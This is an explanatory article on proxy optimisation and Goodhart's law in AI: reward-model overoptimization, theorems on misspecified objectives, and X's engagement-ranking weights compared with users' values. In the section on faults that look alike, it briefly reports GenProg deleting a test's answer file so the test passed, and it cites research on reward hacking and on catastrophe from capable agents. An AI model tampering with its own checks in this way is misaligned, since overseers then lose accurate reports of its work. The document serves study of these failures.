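# The "values amplification" problem: AI systems that pursue whatever can be measured

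## The claim and the terms it uses

People often make decisions using a number that stands in for something harder to measure. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) gives the example of two friends, John and Shelley, who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps, on a long European holiday. They turned down the opera because it would mean too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met the day's step goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more.

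The "values amplification" problem is the claim that artificial intelligence produces this kind of mistake on a much larger scale. On this view, capable AI systems pursue any objective efficiently but have no sense of which objectives are worth pursuing, so people end up optimising the wrong things because they can measure them. Someone with a step counter can at least notice that the holiday is going badly, but an AI system, if the claim is right, can't notice that it is pursuing the wrong objective.

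### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase comes from an undated newsletter by Dewey Labs, a company that sells AI question-answering tools to newsrooms and other expert publishers. The newsletter gives three brief examples. Maximising engagement (recorded user behaviour such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time) brings outrage, minimising the cost per query loses nuance, and generating content at scale produces slop, meaning low-quality machine-made text and images. It offers no data for any of the three. The company also has a commercial interest in the argument, since it presents its own product, a tool with openly stated values built in, as the alternative. It admits that it was tempted to optimise for answer speed and cost per query because they were easy to measure.

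The newsletter reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, analysed 300,000 conversations and counted 3,307 distinct values that Claude expressed. This seems to conflict with the claim, because a system that expresses thousands of values does not obviously lack any sense of what is worth pursuing. Dewey Labs replies that Claude mostly mirrors the values it detects in the user. That may be true, but it is a claim about how one family of models behaves and needs its own evidence.

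The phrase is uncommon, and researchers discuss the idea under other names. The oldest in wide use is *Goodhart's law*. Biologists and social scientists call it "proxy failure", as in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023). Writers on AI risk speak of the "fragility of value". *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) explains this as the claim that if we alter an accurate description of human values and optimise the world for the altered version, the resulting world will not be valuable by the original standard. The closest scholarly claim to the newsletter's is probably that of Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*. They argue that optimising metrics is an old practice at which AI is unusually efficient, "even too efficient", and that the results are often far from optimal. "Iterated amplification"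 is a different idea, a proposal for training AI on hard tasks by breaking them into easier ones.

### Four claims in one

The newsletter's few sentences contain four claims, and it is possible to accept some and reject others:

1. Capable AI systems efficiently pursue whatever objective people give them.
2. They do not judge whether that objective is worth pursuing.
3. People choose objectives because they can measure them.
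4. Greater capability therefore makes a poor choice of objective costlier.

Many computer scientists use "intelligence" to mean something close to the efficient pursuit of objectives. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who considers machines intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. By that definition, a machine that pursues a foolish objective well is fully intelligent, because the worth of the objective is not part of the definition.

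However, a definition cannot establish how real systems behave. Language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing about what matters, and they sometimes refuse instructions. Whether they judge objectives has to be determined by observation. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, but it doesn't settle the question either, because it concerns which minds are possible.

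The claim about measurability concerns people and organisations more than machines. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued a version of it in 2019, that machine learning would favour goals that are easy to measure. Testing the claim requires knowing who picked a measure and why, because ease of measurement is never the only possible explanation. A firm may have chosen a number because it tracks what the firm wants, such as revenue, and would have chosen it even if other things were just as easy to count.

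The argument depends mostly on the word "therefore" in the last claim. If a measure tracks the goal well, though, a more capable system achieves more of the goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also cautions that not every measure becomes harmful under optimisation, and that stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance on the real target. Greater capability worsens results only under certain conditions, which mathematicians and computer scientists have partly worked out.

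The same problem can arise without computers. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) retells a case from James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*. Eighteenth-century German foresters came to treat the forest as a supply of timber and planted trees at precise geometric intervals. Timber production rose, along with revenue and taxes, and the method became the world standard for the next century. But the replanted forests had no undergrowth, so they lost the plants, animals and insects that had lived there. The soil degraded, disease and storms did more damage, and the forest began to die. The decline became visible only after several generations, when foresters had to bring in fertilisers and insecticides and reintroduce birds by hand.

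The foresters' measure was accurate, which is partly why it lasted so long. Schmer-Galunder draws a stronger conclusion from such cases than the Dewey Labs newsletter, which allows for a well-chosen objective. Schmer-Galunder doubts that quantified values are suitable targets for optimisation at all, and uses the term "thin alignment" for optimising behavioural measures stripped of their context.

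### Objectives, optimisers and proxies

An *objective* is the quantity that people build, train or tell a system to increase or reduce. An *optimiser* is any process that searches for options that score well on an objective. Examples include training algorithms, systems that rank posts, AI agents (models that take actions over many steps) and firms, which try out products and prices and keep the profitable ones. The algorithm that adjusts a language model to raise its score is an optimiser, but the finished model may or may not behave like one.

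In machine learning, the objective is a mathematical function. Training a neural network means searching for parameters $\theta$ that reduce a cost function $J(\theta)$, which typically includes a measure of performance on the training examples. Designers still have to make choices, such as how to weigh a frequent medium-sized mistake against a rare large one. Thomas and Uminsky point out that deep learning is by definition a process in which a measure is the target.

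*Reward* is the score that developers train a model to raise in reinforcement learning. The model tries actions, receives a score, and shifts towards the actions that scored higher. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe the standard parts of such a system: a policy, which is its way of behaving; a reward signal, which defines its goal; a "value function", which estimates how much reward the system can expect from a given situation onwards; and usually a model of its environment. Despite the name "value function", no component in this standard design assesses whether the reward is worth having.

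A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of their real goal. The gap between the two can be hard to see from the data alone. Thomas and Uminsky recount a study by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, who looked for the factors in medical records that best predicted a future stroke. Accidental injury, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy all came out as strong predictors, which makes no medical sense. The records showed who had gone to a doctor, been tested and received a billing code for stroke, rather than who had actually had one, so the model was largely picking out people who use a lot of health care.

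Better record-keeping would have narrowed that gap, but some of the difference between a proxy and its goal comes from the conditions under which people have to measure. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives the example of scientific journals, which would ideally know whether a finding will replicate before they accept the paper, but must decide long before anyone can know. Similarly, a test has room for only a limited number of questions. People therefore tend to use proxies they can measure early and without too much effort or expense.

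*Optimisation pressure* is how hard and how widely a process searches for higher scores on its objective. An editor who chooses between two headlines by counting clicks applies light pressure, and the winner may well be the better headline. A system that uses the same proxy but writes ten thousand headlines and keeps the most-clicked one is much more likely to find a headline that gets clicks for another reason, such as being false.

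### Goodhart's law

The classic statement that proxies tend to fail under pressure comes from monetary policy. A bibliography by the Reserve Bank of Australia traces it to "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", a paper by the British economist Charles Goodhart in the proceedings of a July 1975 conference in Sydney. Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..."

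In the early 1970s, central banks began to target the growth of the money supply to control inflation. The money supply can be defined in several ways, and each country tended to pick the measure that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person account on a central-banking blog, the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. The oil shock and a property boom and bust had also disturbed the figures, so the effect of targeting was hard to isolate. The account describes Goodhart's law as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation.

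The best-known version is shorter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put it that way in 1997, in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper about audit in British universities. Goodhart described a tendency, and a relationship between quantities. Strathern's sentence has no "tend to", so read literally it means that every measure used as a target stops being a good measure, which is too strong.

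Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe the failure in a way that is easier to apply. A metric that can improve a system is used so heavily that further optimisation is useless or harmful. On this description, the metric may have worked well at first, and the failure comes from optimising it too far. Let $M$ be the proxy and $V$ the goal. A positive correlation between $M$ and $V$ in past data does not establish that the policy with the highest expected $M$ also has the highest expected $V$, because the data come mostly from conditions in which nobody was trying to maximise $M$.

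The law applies to both people and machines, though in somewhat different ways. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives the example of researchers who publish redundant or preliminary results because institutions judge them by their number of publications. These researchers understand the rule and adapt to it. A proxy can also fail under a training algorithm, which has no such understanding, because a wide enough search will find options that score well for the wrong reasons. In many practical cases both happen together, because an algorithm ranks what people produce and people learn what it ranks highly.

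### Wiener's warning

The application to machines is older than Goodhart's paper. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), discusses programs that learned to play checkers and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, sometimes with unforeseen tactics. Wiener wrote that if people use a machine whose action is too fast and irrevocable for them to intervene, they had better be sure that the purpose put into it is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

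In Wiener's first example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, and may go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In his second, military planners use a war game to train a machine to fight, because there are too few real wars to train it on. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices national survival.

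This argument depends largely on speed. Wiener counted the different time scales on which people and machines act among the chief causes of the danger, because criticism of the machine may arrive long after it could have helped. That is one reason to expect a poor objective to do more harm as the system pursuing it becomes more capable. It also implies that a poor objective need not do much harm where people can see the result early and stop the process easily.

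### Three faults that look alike

Three problems are easy to confuse: a proxy that misses the goal, a bad goal that is measured well, and a system that tampers with its own score. Each needs a different remedy.

Automatic essay grading is an example of a proxy that fails to track its goal. Thomas and Uminsky reported in 2020 that at least 22 American states used software that mainly scored features such as sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and grammatical agreement. Computer-generated gibberish scored well if it contained enough sophisticated words. The education authorities presumably wanted good writing and would have been unhappy with these results. A better measure or a human reader would have helped them.

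Better measurement can't fix a bad goal. Gabriel and Ghazavi cite the route of Interstate 20 through Atlanta, which the city's mayor, Bill Hartsfield, said was to be the boundary between white and Black communities. The road did what its planners wanted, and more precise measurement would only have helped them separate the communities more thoroughly. An AI system can likewise do what its operator wants and harm everyone else it affects, which is why Gabriel and Ghazavi ask for "social value alignment", meaning alignment with a range of voices and perspectives.

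Tampering is a different problem, in which a system interferes with its own scoring. For example, one test of GenProg, an automatic bug-fixing program, compared a program's output with a stored file of correct answers. GenProg deleted the file, and the test passed. The score then no longer measured anything about the program. The natural remedy is to prevent the system from altering the scoring. Researchers often use *reward hacking* for both tampering and exploiting loopholes. Thomas and Uminsky give one example that involved no tampering. A Go-playing program learned to pass forever because passing was an allowed move, and the scoring worked exactly as its programmers had written it.

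In practice, whether a system missed its goal or had a bad one depends on whose goal is in question. Google wrote in 2012 that if people were watching more YouTube, it was a sign that they were happier with what they had found. Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, later said that this approach encouraged conspiracy theories, because viewers who believe that the rest of the media is lying keep watching. Viewing time was a poor proxy if Google wanted happy viewers, but a fairly good measure if it wanted to sell advertising, in which case viewers are objecting to the goal itself.

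## What hard optimisation does to an incomplete goal

Optimising a proxy often helps at first because some improvements don't sacrifice anything people care about. A system can start raising the measured quantity by using idle time and unspent money or cutting obvious waste. When these run out, it can raise the measure further only by taking resources from things the measure leaves out, and eventually those losses may outweigh the gains.

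### A worked example

Suppose people care about two things, $m$ and $u$, and the value they get from them is $V = \sqrt{m} + \sqrt{u}$. The square roots mean that each extra unit of either one adds less value than the one before. The two things draw on the same 100 units of resources, so $m + u \le 100$. The objective counts only $m$.

At the start, $m$ and $u$ are both 36, which gives a value of 12 and leaves 28 units spare. If the system first spends the spare units on $m$, $m$ rises to 64 and the value to 14. The best possible split is 50 each, worth about 14.14, so pursuing the incomplete objective has achieved nearly all of the available improvement. After that, the system can raise $m$ further only by taking units from $u$.

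| Stage | $m$ | $u$ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 36 | 36 | 12 |
| Spare units all spent | 64 | 36 | 14 |
| Taking from $u$ | 81 | 19 | 13.4 |
| Taking from $u$ | 95 | 5 | 12.0 |
| End | 100 | 0 | 10 |

The measure improves at every stage. Gaining the last five units of $m$ sacrifices about as much value as gaining the previous 31, because each unit of $u$ is worth more as $u$ runs out.

The fall depends on four assumptions: the objective omits $u$, $m$ and $u$ compete for the same resources, returns diminish, and nobody stops the system. If value were $m + u$, it would rise from 72 to 100 and stay there however the system divided the units. If $u$ had its own budget, the system would gain nothing by cutting it. If someone stopped the system at $m = 64$, optimising the proxy would have worked well.

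### The general result

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, but the objective they give a machine includes only $J < L$ of them. People always prefer more of each attribute, and each one uses up limited resources. The machine raises its objective as far as it can.

Their first theorem is that if the process settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute included in its goal, so the process would not have finished.

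Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state may not be bad. In the worked example the loss is modest, since $u$ cannot go below zero. Losses without limit require two further conditions:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of value, the set of feasible states worth at least that much is compact.)
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

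Under these conditions, value eventually falls below any given level, regardless of which attributes the objective includes or which algorithm the machine uses. Diminishing returns can satisfy the first condition. For example, it holds if total benefit and total resource use are each the sum of contributions from individual attributes, every attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resources per unit, and the benefit per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

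"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates its result with a simplified social network feed. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100, representing users' limited attention. The highest possible total is 20, with each quantity at 5. If the objective counts only revenue and engagement quality, and the other two fall to zero, the total is about 14.

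### Remedies in the model

One remedy is to make the machine leave every omitted attribute as it is. In the worked example, $u$ stays at 36, $m$ stops at 64 and the value stays at 14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any gain in a suitably chosen objective is then a real gain. This is difficult in practice because the machine has to avoid affecting a large and partly unknown set of things.

People can also replace the objective at regular intervals. When $m$ reaches 64, a unit of resources does more good in $u$ than in $m$, so they tell the machine to raise $u$ instead, and the two move towards 50 each. This works only if the machine doesn't waste resources, because a machine that destroyed a lot of $u$ for a tiny gain in $m$ could do harm before anyone reacted. The machine also has to change the world slowly enough for people to keep up, which is Wiener's argument about speed in mathematical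 form.

Combining the two approaches leads to the best possible state. The machine holds all omitted attributes fixed, and people keep updating the objective to cover the attributes where extra resources currently do the most and the least good. However, to update it, someone must know how much each attribute currently matters, including the ones that nobody measures.

### Noisy measures

A measure can also cover the whole goal but record it inaccurately. Let $M = V + \xi$, where $M$ is the measure, $V$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the error. A positive error then means that the measure makes an option look better than it is. (Papers on the subject sometimes write the relation the other way round.)

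Suppose the goal and the error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected goal is then half the measure:

$$E[V \mid M = t] = \frac{t}{2}$$

An option that scores 4 has an expected value of 2, and the other 2 is error. Anyone who expects a value of 4 will be disappointed, but choosing the highest-scoring option is still best, because a higher score always means a higher expected value.

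This result depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. They become rare much more slowly under a power law than under a normal distribution. Suppose the goal value is still standard normal, but the error exceeds any number $x$ above 1 with probability $1/x^3$. About one option in a thousand then has an error above 10, while fewer than one in $10^{23}$ has a goal value above 10. A search for very high scores will therefore mostly find ordinary options with huge errors.

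El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out what happens for several combinations of goal and error. They considered only the top-scoring fraction of options and asked whether, within that fraction, a higher score still goes with a better result. When the goal and the error are independent, they found that:

- With a normal goal and a normal error, optimisation stays useful. The correlation among the top scorers fades, but very slowly.
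- With a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an exponential error, whose tail is heavier than a normal one, the expected goal rises to a plateau. Further optimisation is useless.
- With the same goal and a power-law error, the expected goal rises and then falls sharply, so further optimisation is harmful.
- With power laws for both, the heavier tail wins. If the goal has the heavier tail, the measure becomes more reliable at the top.

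In the harmful case, the errors follow a power law. A poor option needs a larger error than a good one to pass a high threshold. The larger the required error, the further the actual error tends to exceed it, so the very highest scores go disproportionately to poor options.

The harm in that case is limited, though. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if an independent error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, extreme optimisation returns the goal's expected value to its level before any optimisation. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper bound, the expected value grows without limit. So when errors are independent, extreme optimisation can undo all the earlier progress, but it leaves people with a typical option rather than a terrible one.

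Even a high correlation between measure and goal in past data gives limited protection. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that a correlation of 0.9 justifies selecting only about the top half of options. A correlation of 0.99 justifies selecting the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires 0.99995. These cut-offs do not apply in every case. In one of their calculations, where both goal and error followed power laws, harm began only when selecting about the best one in four million options, whereas the same rule would have set the limit at about one in 256.

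### When the error depends on the goal

In practice, errors often depend on the goal. In the worked example, counting $m$ is most misleading when $u$ is nearly gone. Assuming that errors are independent of the goal therefore excludes some of the most worrying cases.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the goal falls without limit as the measure rises. The measure looks unbiased because its error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal. But extreme errors are most common where the goal's value is lowest, so strong optimisation of the measure selects those cases.

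They also simulated a recommender whose user gradually comes to like whatever it shows. The measure underestimated how quickly the user's taste would drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best version for the user scored 56,539 on the goal, but the version that scored highest on the measure scored only 986 on the goal. This toy model isn't evidence about real users, but it shows that choosing the version with the highest measured score can turn out very badly even when the measure and the goal are well correlated.

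Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption and sorted the possible outcomes into four kinds.

| Outcome | What happens as optimisation gets stronger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The goal reaches its maximum and the measure stays informative | Independent power laws, with the heavier tail in the goal |
| Benign | The goal reaches its maximum, although its correlation with the measure among top scorers fades to zero | Normal goal and normal error |
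| Weak | The goal stays below its maximum | Evenly spread goal and independent exponential error |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum | Exponential goal and a heavy-tailed error that is largest where the goal is low |

The two papers define "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang used the term whenever the correlation among top scorers turned negative. A goal that rises and then falls back to its starting level was strong by their definition, but it is weak by the newer one because it never reaches its minimum.

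For normal distributions, dependence changes less than one might fear. If the goal has variance $a$, the error has variance $b$ and their covariance is $c$, then for a high threshold $t$:

$$E[V \mid M > t] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,t$$

With $a = b = 1$ and $c = 0$, the fraction is one half, as before. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps the fraction positive. Without that assumption, $a + c$ can be negative, in which case raising the measure lowers the goal. But $a + c$ is the covariance between goal and measure, so the two would already be negatively correlated before anyone optimised the measure, and ordinary data could reveal the problem.

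The heavy-tailed example is less reassuring. The expected goal falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, the reverse of what the independent cases suggest. Although this is a single constructed example, it shows that the outcome depends on which options have the large errors as well as on the tails.

### Four ways a measure can fail

These models describe different causes of failure, which Manheim and Garrabrant sort into four mechanisms:

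- *Regressional*: selecting for a high score also selects for error. The student with the top exam mark is probably good, but probably also had a lucky day.
- *Extremal*: extreme scores occur in conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed for which its makers designed it.
- *Causal*: acting on the measure changes or bypasses its connection with the goal. Someone may choose a site for its wind speed and then build so many windmills that they slow the wind.
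- *Adversarial*: other people with different goals exploit the measure. In a story about colonial India, which may not be true, the British paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the reward.

The mechanisms call for different responses. Regressional failure is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but when the errors are normally distributed, it only makes the results fall short of the scores. Extremal failure can turn improvement into decline, and it is hard to predict from data collected under ordinary conditions.

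### The reward-model experiment

In 2022, researchers at OpenAI measured the rise and fall in language models. Developers often train these models with a *reward model*, a second model trained on people's choices to predict which of two answers people will prefer. The reward model's score is a proxy for what people prefer. Measuring the proxy's failure directly would take an enormous number of human judgements.

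Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of the labels to train proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against the proxies by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

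With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. Let $d$ be the distance between the optimised model and the original, defined as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold score followed this curve:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

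Normally distributed, independent error cannot explain the fall in the gold score, because it would let the score keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy may reward length well beyond the point where it helps.

One finding complicates the claim that greater capability makes a poor objective more harmful. When Gao and colleagues optimised a model with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, the larger one gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. In this experiment the damage came from the amount of optimisation, not the size of the model. However, they tested only two sizes, and their GPT-3-era models were too weak to manipulate the scoring deliberately.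 They warned that their curves might break down for models that could.

### Finding the point to stop

A developer who knew where the peak lay could stop optimising there. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates the peak's position to the amount of preference data. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases that gain by only about 40%. The paper's theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

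The evidence for slow growth is strong, because formulas in which the gain rises in proportion to the data, or to its square root, fitted much worse. The exact formula is less certain, since a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxies. The gold model again stood in for people, so the experiment does not measure any difference between the gold model's preferences and human ones.

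Many developers already limit how far a model may move from its original version. Kwa and colleagues prove that this limit gives no guarantee if the reward has a heavy tail, because a model can very rarely give extremely high-scoring answers and still stay close to the original overall. In two open reward models, they found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. That is mildly reassuring, but they observed the rewards, not the errors, and they think the errors are probably not independent of the goal.

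*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance for general-purpose AI, because developers cannot write down the true goal and so cannot know the tail of the error. It concludes that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. The premise is convincing, but people can sometimes observe a breaking point that they cannot calculate. Gao and colleagues found theirs by checking a second score, and a developer can similarly collect fresh human judgements during training. This works when the damage shows up quickly, but the German foresters would have had to wait several generations.

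Waiting to see the damage could be disastrous when an agent is extremely capable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies fixed objectives that score outcomes rather than actions. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent pursuing almost any such objective causes a catastrophe, unless its designer gives it an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random behaviour is safe in the paper's model, as when an untrained robot falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal, however, rearranges the world.

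The result depends on those conditions. Most of the outcomes the agent could bring about must be far worse than the present, and the agent must know its environment well enough to pick the policy that scores best. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable outcomes, as stopping at $m = 64$ does in the worked example.

These results hold whatever the reason for choosing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that an objective can include only some of the attributes, and their theorem holds whichever ones the designers pick. In their recommender example, advertising revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, but value would also rise and then fall if the designers included well-being and left out revenue.

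## Engagement: how X ranks its For You feed

X, formerly Twitter, chooses posts for its For You feed by predicting how each user will react to them. The feed includes posts from accounts users follow and accounts they don't follow, while a separate Following feed shows only posts from followed accounts. X has published much of the ranking code, and several research teams have compared the For You feed with what users say they want.

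### From predictions to a feed

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog's reading of the code that X published in August 2026, describes the process roughly as follows:

1. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts.
2. For each post, a model predicts the chance that this particular user will like it, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author, report it and so on. It makes about sixty predictions per post.
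3. The system multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results.
4. It adjusts the totals. For example, it multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75 and marks down repeated posts by the same author.
5. It sorts the posts, keeps the top 50 and shows 35. The other 15 are spares, because a later check removes some posts.

The user's reactions then join the history from which the model makes its next predictions. In its documentation, X (2026) gives the central formula, which for an action $a$ with weight $w_a$ is:

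$$\text{score} = \sum_a w_a \, P(a)$$

The model learns the probabilities from behaviour, but people at X choose the weights. Unwelcome reactions such as blocking and reporting have negative weights.

The weights can change which post ranks higher. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a calm post and a 0.4% chance of replying to it, while both chances are 2% for an infuriating post. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an online guide to the code, gives the 2023 weights as 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. Counting only likes and replies, the calm post would score 0.104 and the infuriating one 0.28. By August 2026 an ordinary reply had a weight of 5, but a reply to an original post had a weight of 20 if the user and the author followed each other.

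| Weights | Calm post | Infuriating post |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.104 | 0.28 |
| August 2026, both posts from strangers | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| August 2026, calm post from a mutual follow | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The table counts only likes and replies and leaves out the later adjustments. The infuriating post outscores the calm one by a wide margin under the 2023 weights and by a smaller margin under the newer ones. The calm post scores higher only when its author and the user follow each other. The user's behaviour is the same in all three rows.

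The August 2026 code gave a report a weight of −234. As JOPR explains, the formula multiplies this weight by the predicted chance that this viewer will report the post and doesn't count reports already made. People often misread the weights as exchange rates, which is how a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are also far rarer than likes, so they need a large weight to affect the ranking at all. The same is true of replies, so a weight 27 times that of a like does not by itself show that X valued replies 27 times as much.

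Platforms have at least two reasons to rank by engagement. Ziv Epstein, who has studied X's feed, said in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), "Engagement is easy to measure, so the platforms use it as the primary metric." The other reason is money. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) points out that social media companies usually earn their money from advertising and so want people to stay longer. In Twitter's internal experiments, people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with a chronological one. Engagement, like YouTube's viewing time, may therefore have been a good measure of what the company wanted.

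### What has changed since 2023

Twitter first published its ranking code in March 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called it an engagement ranker like those most large platforms use. He considered the weights the most important part of the release, since no major platform had published its formula before. He welcomed that the code apparently gave no weight to pausing over a post, because ranking by such reflexes promotes content that people can't help staring at. The August 2026 code includes viewing time, with a weight of 0.004 per second, so about two minutes of predicted viewing adds as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty.

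X says its predictions now come from a neural network adapted from Grok-1, a language model by Elon Musk's company xAI. Social Media Today reported Musk's statement that AI alone had driven the ranking since November 2025. X also says it has removed every hand-made feature, so engineers no longer tell the model which facts about a post or a user are relevant. The model learns this from the user's past behaviour. Engineers still set how much each prediction counts in the ranking, so the new system has the same kind of objective as the old one, with a more capable predictor.

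X keeps changing the weights. Peter Mick, an X user who uses an AI model to help him follow each code release, listed the newest weights in early December 2026 (Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*).

| Predicted action | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follow | 20 | 20 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 20 |
| Marking "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
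| Report | −234 | −234 |

The penalty for a predicted "not interested" has grown since August, but the weight of a like has grown faster. A predicted "not interested" offset about 86 equally probable likes in August and offsets about 79 now. Mick concludes that "not interested" now counts more against a post, which is true in absolute terms, but the order of the feed depends on the weights relative to each other.

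Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub* in August 2026 that Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, said the company published the code so that outsiders could audit and criticise it. But code alone is limited evidence. Narayanan noted in 2023 that outsiders could not run Twitter's trained models, because releasing them would violate users' privacy, and that a feed's effects depend on how the algorithm and its users influence each other. Researchers have to collect real feeds to learn what the feed does to people.

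### Users' values and the feed

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of a feed with its users' values. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 active X users in the United States, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and societal security, from a widely used theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They installed a browser extension that collected their For You and Following feeds. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed.

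This design let the researchers separate the effect of users' choices from that of the algorithm. Users choose which accounts to follow, and the algorithm selects which of those accounts' posts go into the For You feed. Epstein and colleagues call a value "amplified" if the algorithm is more likely to select posts expressing it.

People followed accounts whose posts matched their values fairly well. The average rank correlation between a user's values and those in the posts was 0.30, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order), and it did not differ by party. The average correlation between a user's values and the algorithm's selection was −0.15, so the values that people ranked highly tended to be the ones the algorithm promoted less. It favoured posts about following rules, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring, dependability and concern for everyone.

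A correlation of −0.15 is weak, and it hides a large difference between the parties:

| Compared with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same, in a replication | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values users thought it amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
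| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The first study found a slight mismatch for Republicans, but the replication found a slight match, so only the finding about Democrats is solid. Both groups thought the feed suited them better than it did.

The lower rows suggest an explanation. People liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but Democrats on average replied to posts that did not. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded interactions, yet the 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If those weights still applied in autumn 2024 and the model's predictions matched the observed frequencies, replies would have contributed at least about twice as much to the scores as likes. A user who argued with an infuriating post would then have received more posts like it and argued with those too.

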